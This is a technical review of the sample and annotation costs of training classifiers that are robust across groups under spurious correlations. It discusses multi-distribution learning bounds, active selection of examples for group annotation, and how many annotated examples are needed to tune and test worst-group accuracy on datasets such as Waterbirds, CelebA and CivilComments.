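Researchers in multi-distribution learning study how many examples a learner needs to do well on each of *G* groups at once. This number depends on ε, the amount by which the worst-group error may exceed the best achievable, and on the model's complexity. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension *V*, the largest number of points that the models under consideration can label in every possible way. For a last layer with 2,048 features, *V* is 2,049.

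If the learner decides in advance to draw the same number of examples from every group, the standard guarantee requires about *GV*/ε² examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that a learner needs far fewer if it chooses which group to sample as it goes. Their algorithm shifts weight towards groups with a high loss, much as Group DRO does, and uses the weights to choose which groups to sample next. For a finite set of models, the number of groups then adds to the number of examples required instead of multiplying it.

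Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended this to any set of models with a finite VC dimension. Apart from logarithmic factors, the cost is

$$\frac{V+G}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and no algorithm can improve on it. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound at about the same time. For the last layer above, going from 4 to 16 groups would raise this cost by less than 1%, whereas equal samples fixed in advance would cost four times as much.

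But this guarantee is for a randomised classifier, which picks one of several models at random for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a single model from the original set can require about *GV*/ε² examples, even when the learner chooses where to sample. Last-layer retraining produces a single linear classifier, so the smaller bound does not automatically apply to it.

Sampling on demand also takes several rounds of annotation and training. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, calculated how many, for problems where some model in the set makes no errors. With a single round, the cost is about *GV*/ε. With *r* rounds, it is about

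$$\frac{G^{2/r}\,V+G}{\varepsilon}$$

and a more elaborate algorithm gets the factor on *V* down to √*G* in three rounds. For 16 groups, that means a factor of 4 instead of 16. Early rounds are valuable because one group may be much harder than the others, and the learner cannot know which one until it has sampled them all. When no model is perfect, the best algorithm in the paper needs about √*G* rounds to reach the lowest cost.

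Wrong class labels increase the number of samples each additional group requires. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies the case where the same classifier is best for every group, but some of the labels are randomly wrong. With a single group and moderate noise, the number of samples needed remains proportional to 1/ε. With many groups, it also includes a *G*/ε² term unless the learner treats each group as a separate problem.

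The extra examples are needed to check whether a classifier is already good enough on each group. Telling an error rate of η from one of η + ε takes about (η + ε)/ε² examples. For a tolerance of 2 percentage points, that is about 50 examples per group without noise and 175 when 5% of the labels are wrong, ignoring constants. Matching the best possible error on every group separately, when those errors are unknown, adds a further term of about *G*√*V*/ε. Hill and colleagues note that even Waterbirds contains incorrect class labels, so label noise is a practical concern.

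### From examples to annotations

In all these results, the learner can request an example from any group. A developer whose photographs are labeled by hair color but not by gender can request a blond person but not a blond man. Finding one blond man in CelebA takes about 17 annotations of blond people, and finding one non-blond man takes about 2 annotations of non-blond people. The group that the algorithm samples most is often the one that takes the most annotations to find.

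With random annotation, the examples of all groups arrive together. If group *g* has a share *p<sub>g</sub>* and the method needs *m<sub>g</sub>* of its examples, the budget is therefore roughly

$$\max_{g}\frac{m_g}{p_g}$$

The division by *p<sub>g</sub>* is certain, but the values of *m<sub>g</sub>* are uncertain because the theorems give growth rates with unknown or very loose constants. *m<sub>g</sub>* therefore has to come from experiments such as the CelebA ablation, and a value measured on one dataset is at best a plausible guide for another. In general, finding *k* examples of each of *G* separate groups takes at least *kG* annotations, because the rarest group has a share of at most 1/*G*.

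### Each attribute multiplies the groups

A dataset with two classes and *A* binary attributes has 2 × 2<sup>*A*</sup> groups. The rarest group's share can shrink faster than the number of groups grows. If each attribute has a rare value found in 10% of a class, independently of the others, the rarest group makes up 0.1<sup>*A*</sup> of that class.

| Binary attributes | Groups | Minimum for 25 of every group | 25 of the rarest group, annotating its class only |
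|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 250 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 16 | 400 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 800 | 250,000 |

This assumes the attributes are independent, but real attributes may occur together more or less often. Even so, a dataset can quickly run out of examples. If 10% of the blond men in CelebA's validation set had a second attribute, there would be only about 18 such examples, so even annotating the whole set could not yield 25.

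One way to avoid this growth is to treat the attributes separately instead of forming every combination. CivilComments records eight kinds of identity: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions. Combining them in every possible way with the two classes would make 512 groups. The version with 16 groups pairs each identity with each class, so a toxic comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to two groups. The number of groups then grows in proportion to the number of attributes, but a failure specific to comments about Muslim women may go unnoticed.

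LaBonte et al. and Hill et al. use the version that merges the eight identities into a single attribute, leaving four groups. This requires much less annotation. An annotator can stop at the first identity in a comment, and needs to annotate only about 43 toxic comments to find 25 that mention any identity. Finding 25 that mention a particular identity would take 1,250 annotations if that identity appears in 2% of toxic comments.

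Merging can also hide a failure on one identity, because a merged group's accuracy is an average. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of toxic comments that mention common identities but only 40% of those that mention a rare one. If the rare identity makes up 5% of the merged group, the group's accuracy is still 83%. Published results for deep feature reweighting are consistent with this, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.8% on the four merged groups and 70.1% on the sixteen. These results come from separate experiments, so merging may not account for the whole difference.

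Retraining on merged groups may not fix such a failure. Balancing the merged groups gives comments with an identity as much influence as comments without one, but the rare identity still makes up only 5% of its merged group.

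## Does choosing which examples to annotate help?

Annotating within one class reduces the number of annotations needed to find rare examples, and a method that could guess which examples are rare would reduce it further. Choosing examples this way probably works, but researchers have mostly tested it for deciding which examples get a *class* label, not a group annotation. In those tests, informed choice usually found far more minority examples than random choice did, but accuracy did not always improve.

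### Class labels and group annotations

In active learning, a model picks examples from a large unlabelled pool and a person labels them. The person normally supplies the class and ignores the background, so these labels don't count towards the annotation budget.

A developer who needs group annotations usually has the class labels already, so the classifier's mistakes can guide the search.

Work on fairness often merges choosing examples for class labels with choosing examples for group annotations. *Fair Active Learning* (2020) picks examples for labelling by balancing accuracy against a fairness measure. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) assumes that the learner has each person's protected attribute before it requests the class label. Direct tests of choosing examples for group annotation appear scarce. One is *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations* (Wang,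 Du and colleagues, 2022). Its results favour informed choice over random choice, but it measures fairness instead of worst-group accuracy.

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest way to choose is to ask about the examples on which the model is least confident. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, requested class labels for the examples with the highest value of

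$$a(x)=-\max_{y}\,p(y\mid x)$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to class *y*. On Waterbirds, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on 40 labelled images and then added 320 more, five at a time. On validation images with balanced backgrounds, average accuracy was 11 points higher than with random choice. On landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, it was 25 points higher. Uncertainty sampling needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random choice.

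The bird and the background suggest the same class in a typical Waterbirds image but different classes in a minority image, so a model that has learned something about both is less confident on minority images. The network therefore selected images from both minority groups much more often than random choice would have. Its advantage over random choice also grew as Tamkin and colleagues made the minority images rarer, which is when random choice wastes the most labels.

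The gain was much smaller on unedited photographs. In a dataset where pictures with people usually contained a building and pictures without people usually contained a tree, uncertainty sampling added only 2 points. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling did not help or reduced accuracy, and on Waterbirds it selected too many pictures of water, regardless of the bird. Even with pretraining, it did no better than random choice on tissue scans and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used for pretraining, so a team working on medical images has little reason to expect the Waterbirds result.

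Uncertainty sampling did not need a validation set to decide when to stop training. Tamkin and colleagues stopped once the training loss fell to 0.1% of its initial value. In twelve smaller runs with 96 labels each, this gave an average accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 83.6% when they used validation accuracy to decide when to stop. Choosing examples at random with the same stopping rule gave 69.9%.

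### Selective last-layer finetuning

LaBonte and colleagues choose examples by comparing two versions of the same network, one from early in training and one from the end. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning, has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the network after 10%, 20% or 50% of its training.
2. Run the held-out examples through the saved copy and the final network, and measure how much the two predictions differ.
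3. Request class labels for the *n* examples with the largest difference, where *n* is 20, 100 or 500.
4. Train the last layer a little further on those examples, with the classes balanced, starting from its existing weights.

If *f* is the final network, *g* the early copy and *X* the held-out data, the reweighting set is

$$D=\underset{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{x\in S}c\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

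where *c* is the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. An earlier version, described by LaBonte, Kumar and Muthukumar, in *Dropout Disagreement*, compares the network with a copy of itself in which some units are randomly switched off (dropout). It reached 95% of the performance of deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds and CelebA with up to 7.5 times fewer class labels.

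A theorem explains why disagreement should favour minority examples. Suppose that both versions compute a score of the form

$$\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x)+\beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)+\text{other features}$$

The features φ are the same in both versions, and so is the sum α + β, but the final network has spurious weight β and the early copy has β′. The two scores then differ by

$$|\beta-\beta'|\cdot|\phi_{\text{core}}(x)-\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)|$$

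The core and spurious features differ more in a minority example, where they have opposite signs, than in a majority example, where they have the same sign. If the core feature has size 2 and the spurious feature has size 1, they differ by 3 in a minority example and by 1 in a majority example.

It doesn't matter which version relies more on the spurious feature. This is useful on CivilComments, where the early version is more robust because worst-group accuracy falls during training. But if both versions rely on the spurious feature equally, β equals β′ and disagreement is uninformative.

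The next table compares this choice with choosing the same kind of set at random. It also includes the dropout version and a version that picks the held-out examples with the highest loss, which requires class labels for every held-out example. Figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Choice of examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
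|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Disagreement with early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 |
| Highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |

Choosing examples by disagreement with the early copy beat choosing them at random by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on CelebA and 5.7 on MultiNLI, but lost by 1.4 on CivilComments. With only three runs and such large spreads between them, none of these differences is reliable. The clearer benefit may be consistency, which matters because a developer who pays for labels gets only one set. On CelebA, results varied by 6.4 points with random choice and by 0.9 with disagreement.

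Much of the method's success on CelebA comes from factors other than which examples it chooses. Even with at most 500 examples chosen at random, it did better than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, which gave 73.7%. Selective finetuning also differs in starting from the old weights. In addition, LaBonte and colleagues tuned its settings, including *n*, with group annotations, but used fixed settings for class-balanced retraining.

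The number of minority examples doesn't explain the pattern either. On CivilComments, selecting examples by disagreement raised the worst group's share of the reweighting set from 7% to 24%, but accuracy did not improve. On MultiNLI, the share rose only from 2% to 4%, and accuracy improved the most. Selecting by total variation distance, the measure of disagreement used in the theorem, also did worse than random choice on CelebA, with 72.9% accuracy.

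Choosing the most difficult examples, those with the highest loss, is risky. On CivilComments, the last layer could fit less than 1% of the high-loss comments, and worst-group accuracy fell to 62.7%. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that such examples are too hard to learn without changing the features. That can't fully explain the result, because the last layer also fit almost none of the high-loss examples on MultiNLI, where the method did well.

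*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) found a similar contrast when training on a chosen 5% of the data. On Waterbirds, the most difficult examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 40.5% for random ones. On CivilComments, the most difficult examples gave 5.0%, compared with 77.9% for random ones. Their average accuracy was 10%, far below guessing, so the model must have learned mostly wrong answers from them. Comments of medium difficulty gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%.

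### Finding minority examples without profiting from them

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separate the choice of examples from their use in training. They start with 4,500 class-labelled examples and request five more batches of 100. In ordinary active learning, the new examples join the labelled set and the network trains on all of it, whereas their method, Cumulative Active Meta-Learning, keeps each batch separate.

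They tested three ways of choosing which examples to annotate. "Confidence" picks the examples on which the model is least sure, CoreSet picks examples that represent the whole pool, and BADGE picks examples that are both uncertain and different from one another. One of the datasets is Dominoes, whose images combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. The class is the kind of photograph, and each kind usually appears with the same digit.

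The table gives accuracy on the examples that break the correlation, pooled across the minority groups, so accuracy on the worst of these groups could be lower.

| Choice of queries | Minority share of queries, Dominoes | Dominoes, ordinary training | Dominoes, new method | CivilComments, ordinary training | CivilComments, new method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 3.6% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
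| Confidence | 35.8% | 40.6% | 53.3% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| CoreSet | 54.4% | 41.0% | 68.8% | 39.1% | 63.1% |
| BADGE | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 62.7% |

On Dominoes, informed choice found 8 to 15 times as many minority examples as random choice, and these raised accuracy under ordinary training by about 15 points. But CoreSet found far more of them than BADGE, with almost the same accuracy. On CivilComments, informed choice with ordinary training was no better than random choice, and accuracy rose to between 58% and 63% only when the network used the queries differently. Finding more minority examples therefore does not always improve accuracy.

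Chew and Wang give two reasons for this. The new examples are a small part of the data, so they have little effect on the average loss. A large network can also memorise them while still relying on the spurious feature.

The new method addresses both problems through its objective. After *n* batches, the network minimises

$$L_n(\theta)=\ell_{0}(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{i}\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\big)$$

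where ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the average loss on the initial data, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average loss on batch *i*, and η is a small step size. Each term in the sum takes a trial step that would reduce the earlier objective, then measures the loss on the new batch. For the first batch, this is approximately

$$\ell_1(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\ell_0(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_1(\theta)$$

The second part is lowest when the two gradients point in the same direction, which means that learning from the old data also helps on the new examples. Relying on the background does not meet this condition, because it lowers the loss on typical images but raises it on minority ones. The objective for each later batch includes the earlier batches, which is why the method is called cumulative.

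The objective also gives the queries much more weight. The five batches contribute a tenth of the loss in ordinary training, but they account for five of the six terms in the new objective because each batch has its own term. If the initial examples were drawn at random, minority examples would have roughly 46% of the total weight for CoreSet on Dominoes, instead of about 9%. Chew and Wang do not compare their method with ordinary training that gives the queries this extra weight, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the trial step.

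Extra weight is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the new method also raised accuracy with random queries on CivilComments by 9 points. Random queries have about the same mix of groups as the initial data, so weighting them more heavily hardly changes the balance between groups. The queries may also have differed between the two kinds of training, because each network selected its own.

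The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those from other studies because Chew and Wang changed the dataset. They made the two classes equal in size and arranged the data so that 95% of toxic comments mention an identity and 95% of non-toxic comments do not. On this version, the new method with BADGE reached 69.0%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary training, but a run took 14 hours instead of 5. Their Waterbirds data also have equal classes.

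A developer who also recorded the spurious attribute of each query could keep the queries out of the network's training and refit only the last layer on a group-balanced sample of them, which would take less compute than training the whole network on them. On Dominoes, 500 informed queries contained between 150 and 272 minority examples. Deep feature reweighting worked on Waterbirds with 133 images per group, so 500 queries could be enough for a dataset with few groups, although Chew and Wang did not test this.

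### Sampling from the currently worst group

A learner can also choose which group to sample next, as in on-demand sampling, instead of scoring individual examples. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020), the algorithm measures every group's loss on a fixed comparison set at each step, draws a new example from the group with the highest loss, and takes one gradient step on it. It returns the average of the parameters from all *T* steps.

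If the loss is convex, as it is for a logistic regression on fixed features, the average parameters θ̄ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{g}R_g(\bar\theta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{g}R_g(\theta)\;+\;\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}}\;+\;2\Delta$$

Here *R<sub>g</sub>* is the true average loss on group *g*, *W* is the largest distance the parameters can move from their starting point, and *L* is the largest possible gradient. With high probability, Δ bounds the difference between the losses on the comparison set and the true losses. Halving the middle term takes four times as many new examples. More new examples do not reduce Δ, which depends mainly on how many examples of the smallest group the comparison set contains. The method therefore needs rare examples both to learn from and to measure the loss.

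The guarantee does not cover training a whole neural network, but Abernethy and colleagues also tried the rule on a small one. The network predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, and the rule improved results for the worst-performing age group.

Always sampling from the group that looks worst can go wrong when the estimates are noisy. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) found that this often led to the wrong mixture of groups on artificial data. Its algorithm adds a margin to each group's measured loss, with larger margins for groups with few examples, and samples from the group with the highest total. It also samples from any group that has far too few examples. Under some assumptions, the worst group's excess loss then shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* with *n* examples, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better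 in general.

The practical benefit depends on whether the worst group is rare. In a set of face photographs classified by gender and grouped by ethnicity, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the data. Adaptive sampling clearly beat sampling the groups equally or in their natural proportions. In a dataset of incomes, accuracy was lowest for white men, who made up 63% of the data. All methods ended at about 80.5% accuracy for this group, roughly the best a logistic regression can do even when trained only on white men.

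An adaptive method can waste most of its budget on a group like that. Shekhar and colleagues reduced the waste by also tracking whether new examples were still improving each group's accuracy. On artificial data, this left the worst group's accuracy unchanged and raised the other group's by 4 points. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population.

All of this assumes that the learner can request a new example from a chosen group. A hospital can do that for age groups because it knows a patient's age before it collects anything else. A developer with unannotated photographs cannot, and would need to annotate about 1,700 blond people in CelebA to get 100 draws of blond men, though the guarantee counts only the 100 draws.

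### Choosing examples for a group annotation

Wang and colleagues get around this by predicting the groups. In their method, Active Penalization of Discrimination, all class labels are known and the network's features stay fixed. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a small model on the annotated examples that predicts the sensitive attribute from the features.
2. Use its predictions to sort the unannotated examples into groups, and select the group on which the classifier is least accurate relative to the average for that class.
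3. Within that group, choose the example that is least like any annotated one, and ask a person to record its attribute.
4. Refit the classifier with a penalty on differences between the two attribute values in true and false positive rates.

If *U<sub>g</sub>* contains the unannotated examples in the selected group, *S* the annotated examples and *h*(*x*) the features of *x*, the third step chooses

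$$x^{*}=\underset{x\in U_g}{\arg\max}\;\min_{x'\in S}\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|$$

Wang and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, including ones on incomes and loan defaults, and on two CelebA tasks, predicting wavy hair and youth. For the same number of annotations and the same accuracy, their method produced a fairer classifier than random choice, uncertainty sampling or a method that spreads its choices over the whole dataset. Random choice was almost always the worst. With less than 3% of the data annotated, the results were comparable to those of Group DRO with all of it annotated.

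Wang and colleagues measured fairness by comparing true and false positive rates between the two attribute values. A classifier can improve on that measure by getting worse on the better group, so the results don't show that worst-group accuracy improved. Their random baseline also chooses examples without using the class labels. Annotating at random within the class that contains the rare group would be a stronger baseline. A 3% budget can also be large, since 3% of CelebA's training set is nearly 4,900 images.

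They also prove a bound on the difference in loss between the two attribute values:

$$\varepsilon+\min\left\{M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2N}},\;K\delta\right\}$$

*N* is the number of annotated examples with the attribute value that has the higher loss, and δ is the largest distance from any example with that value to its nearest annotated one. The other symbols are constants, and the bound holds with probability 1 − γ. Selecting the right group increases *N*, and selecting unusual examples reduces δ. Because the bound takes the smaller of the two terms, it doesn't show that a method needs both steps. Wang and colleagues' experiment on one of the tabular datasets is better evidence, because removing either step made fairness considerably worse.

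Results from methods that infer group labels suggest that choosing which examples to annotate could reduce the number of annotations needed to find rare ones. As a rough estimate for Waterbirds, annotating only the classifier errors that Zhu and colleagues collected would find 45 waterbirds on land with about 100 annotations, whereas annotating waterbirds at random would take about 890.

An existing vision-language model can save even more annotations if it recognises the attribute. If CLIP labels gender as accurately on CelebA's training set as it did in Jiang and colleagues' tests, at least two-thirds of the blond people it labels as men are men. Finding 25 blond men would then take fewer than 40 annotations instead of about 420.

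The saving is smaller when the predictor itself needs annotations. With Nam and colleagues' predictor, finding each further blond man would take about 2.6 annotations instead of 17. But the predictor used 993 annotations, so it would reduce the total only after about 70 blond men had been found.

These estimates count the examples found, which are not a random sample of their group. The annotator never sees a blond man whom the predictor takes for a woman, or a waterbird on land that the classifier already gets right. A last layer retrained on a group-balanced set of these examples could still fail on the kind of minority example that the search misses. Using part of the annotation budget for random examples from the same class would add some of the missed examples.

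## How many annotations does it take to tune and test a model?

Developers normally need group annotations to choose a method's settings and to measure the result on each group, even when training does not require them. About ten examples from the smallest group have sometimes been enough for tuning, but even a few hundred leave an uncertainty of several points in the measured result.

### Settings that depend on group labels

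Just Train Twice shows that a method can train without group labels and still depend on them. Liu and colleagues train a second network on data that repeats the examples the first network got wrong. This adds two settings to those of standard training: *T*, the number of epochs (passes through the data) in the first run, and λ, the number of times each of those examples appears in the new training data.

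On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training set.

The method works only if the first network stops training at the right time. If it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when *T* was between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose *T*, λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters using worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

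They also tuned two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO trains on a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest current loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to the examples on which the biased network has high loss. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy depended on the tuning criterion.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average accuracy | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
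|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Standard training tuned by worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods did worse than this when tuned by average accuracy. Tuning by average accuracy tended to select weaker penalties and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise the rare examples.

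Newer methods still depend on group labels in this way. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns a network's features without group labels, but uses an annotated validation set to refit the last layer, tune its penalty and choose between saved versions of the network. It compares these versions after refitting, because a version that does poorly on the worst group before refitting can still have features that support a good classifier. A developer who plans to refit the last layer should therefore not use annotations to rank networks before that step.

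### Tuning on a small part of the validation set

Liu and colleagues retuned Just Train Twice with smaller validation sets. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy. The image counts follow from the size of each validation set, and those for the smallest group are approximate.

| Share annotated | Waterbirds: images (smallest group) | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA: images (smallest group) | Worst-group accuracy |
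|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1,199 (133) | 86.7% | 19,867 (182) | 81.1% |
| 20% | 240 (27) | 84.0% | 3,973 (36) | 81.1% |
| 10% | 120 (13) | 86.9% | 1,987 (18) | 81.1% |
| 5% | 60 (7) | 76.0% | 993 (9) | 82.2% |

A tenth of the annotations was enough on both datasets. With a twentieth, accuracy fell by almost 11 points on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. (The paper's caption places the drop on CelebA, but its figures show it on Waterbirds.)

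The three identical CelebA results suggest that tuning selected the same settings each time. The rise to 82.2% amounts to two more correct answers among the 180 blond men in the test set. Liu and colleagues give only one result for each size, so it is unclear how often another sample of 60 Waterbirds images would have led to an equally poor choice.

LaBonte and colleagues cut the group annotations further, to 1%, which left 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They compared deep feature reweighting, which fits the last layer to the annotated examples, with selective last-layer finetuning, which uses them only to choose settings. Selective finetuning kept more of its accuracy when annotations were very scarce.

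It is surprising that so few images are of any use for tuning. If the 99 CelebA images are a random sample of the validation set, the chance that none of them shows a blond man is

$$\left(1-\frac{182}{19{,}867}\right)^{99}\approx 0.40$$

Six random Waterbirds images include all four groups less than a fifth of the time. When a group is missing, the "worst-group accuracy" used for tuning is the lowest accuracy among the groups present.

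Tuning can work with so few annotations partly because a poor choice does little harm. Selective finetuning chooses from 27 candidates, which combine three sizes of reweighting set, three learning rates and three early copies of the network. If most of the candidates are good, even a random choice will usually be acceptable. Deep feature reweighting, by contrast, has to determine 2,048 weights from the same few images, and it could produce a classifier worse than the original.

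The groups in the sample can also stand in for a missing one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard training correctly classified 89.1% of blond women and at least 95% of each non-blond group. If the sample had no blond men, blond women would therefore usually have the lowest accuracy. Settings that make a network more likely to answer "blond" improve accuracy for blond women, and probably for blond men too.

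### How precisely can a group's accuracy be measured?

Testing needs more examples than tuning because the developer wants to know the accuracy itself, not just which candidate is better. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *A* and the test set contains *n* random examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.4 points for CelebA's 180 blond men at an accuracy of 88%, so a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 5 points either way. With 8 blond men at the same accuracy, the standard error is 11.5 points. For Waterbirds, with 642 waterbirds on land and an accuracy of 90%, it is 1.2 points.

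Many published differences on CelebA are smaller than this. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, deep feature reweighting scored 88.3% and Group DRO 88.9%, a difference of about one of the 180 blond men in the test set. The ± figures in such comparisons usually describe how much results vary between training runs tested on these same men. They don't include the uncertainty from testing on so few men, which more training runs would not reduce.

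Comparing two models on the same images removes some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If exactly one of the two models is right on *m* of the *n* examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √*m*/*n*. If this happens on 18 of the 180 blond men, the standard error is also 2.4 points. One model would have to beat the other by almost 5 points, or about eight men, for the difference to be clear.

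Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. A standard error of 1 point at an accuracy of 88% would require 1,056 blond men, and finding that many would mean annotating almost 18,000 blond people. For a group this rare, an accurate test can require far more annotations than training or tuning the model.

### Why the measured worst group tends to look too bad

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem: it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Each group's measured accuracy is correct on average, but the minimum tends to pick out a group that was unlucky in the sample. In symbols, where *Â<sub>g</sub>* is the measured accuracy on group *g*,

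$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat A_g\Big]\;\le\;\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_g\big]=\min_g A_g$$

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of four groups, and the test set has 25 examples per group. The measured worst-group accuracy will be about 84% on average. With 16 such groups, it will average about 78%, even though the classifier is still right 90% of the time on each group.

The bias is small when one group does much worse than the rest, as usually happens after standard training, because that group then nearly always has the minimum score. A successful robust method brings the groups' scores closer together, which makes the bias larger. A small test set can therefore understate how much the method helped.

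Choosing between candidates creates a bias in the other direction. The highest measured worst-group accuracy is likely to be partly due to luck on the validation examples, so the chosen candidate's validation score tends to be too high. This bias grows as the developer tries more candidates. The final measurement therefore needs annotated examples that were not used to choose the model.

### What would guarantee a good choice?

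A standard argument shows how many examples are enough to choose safely between *K* candidates on *G* groups. Suppose the validation set has *n* independent examples from each group. Let *A<sub>c,g</sub>* be candidate *c*'s true accuracy on group *g*, and *Â<sub>c,g</sub>* its measured accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one measurement is off by *t* or more:

$$P\big(|\hat A_{c,g}-A_{c,g}|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}$$

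There are *KG* measurements. The chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), or 2*KG*e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for *n* gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2KG}{\delta}$$

For 27 candidates, 4 groups, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, this is (1/0.005) × ln(4,320), or about 1,670 examples per group. CelebA has 1,749 blond men in its training, validation and test sets combined.

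Even then, the chosen candidate could be 10 points worse than the best one. If every measurement is within *t* of the truth, each candidate's measured worst-group accuracy is also within *t* of its true value. The chosen candidate's score may be too high by *t* and the best candidate's too low by *t*, so the true gap can be as large as 2*t*. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points takes four times as many examples, or about 6,700 per group.

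The number of candidates has little effect on how many examples are needed, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. Trying 270 candidates instead of 27 adds about 460 examples per group. Measuring even a single candidate to within 5 points on every group would take about 1,010 per group, which accounts for most of the requirement.

The bound is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for accuracies near 50%, where measurements are noisiest. For accuracies around 88%, a normal approximation gives about 520 examples per group for the same tolerance. That is still more than fifty times the roughly nine blond men that Liu and colleagues used to tune Just Train Twice.

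The difference arises mainly because the bound covers every possible set of candidates, including ones that are hard to tell apart. In practice, large differences in accuracy are easy to detect. Suppose one candidate is right on 81% of blond men and another on 41%, like the two versions of Just Train Twice tuned by different criteria. Even if their errors are independent, the better one will get more of nine blond men right about 95% of the time. If the candidates' accuracies are 84% and 81%, testing them on nine men is little better than choosing at random, but the wrong choice lowers accuracy by only 3 points.

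Tuning with so few examples becomes unreliable when a method is sensitive to its settings, because a much worse setting can score well by chance. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images from each minority group, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one dataset, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with much less accurate inferred ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

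### Choosing by the difference between classes

A developer can avoid annotating the validation set by choosing models with a criterion that uses only class labels. The simplest is worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues use when the spurious attribute is unknown. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, instead choose the model whose accuracy differs least between classes. For *C* classes, they minimise the average difference over all pairs:

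$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Acc}(i)-\text{Acc}(j)\big|$$

Their method, BAM, resembles Just Train Twice but makes the first stage deliberately more biased. Each training example *i* gets its own adjustable numbers *b<sub>i</sub>*, which are added to the network's output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. For an example that breaks the spurious correlation, changing *b<sub>i</sub>* reduces the loss more easily than learning the core feature does, so the network itself is less likely to learn the example. Li and colleagues then remove the adjustments, collect the examples the network gets wrong, and continue training the same network with those examples repeated.

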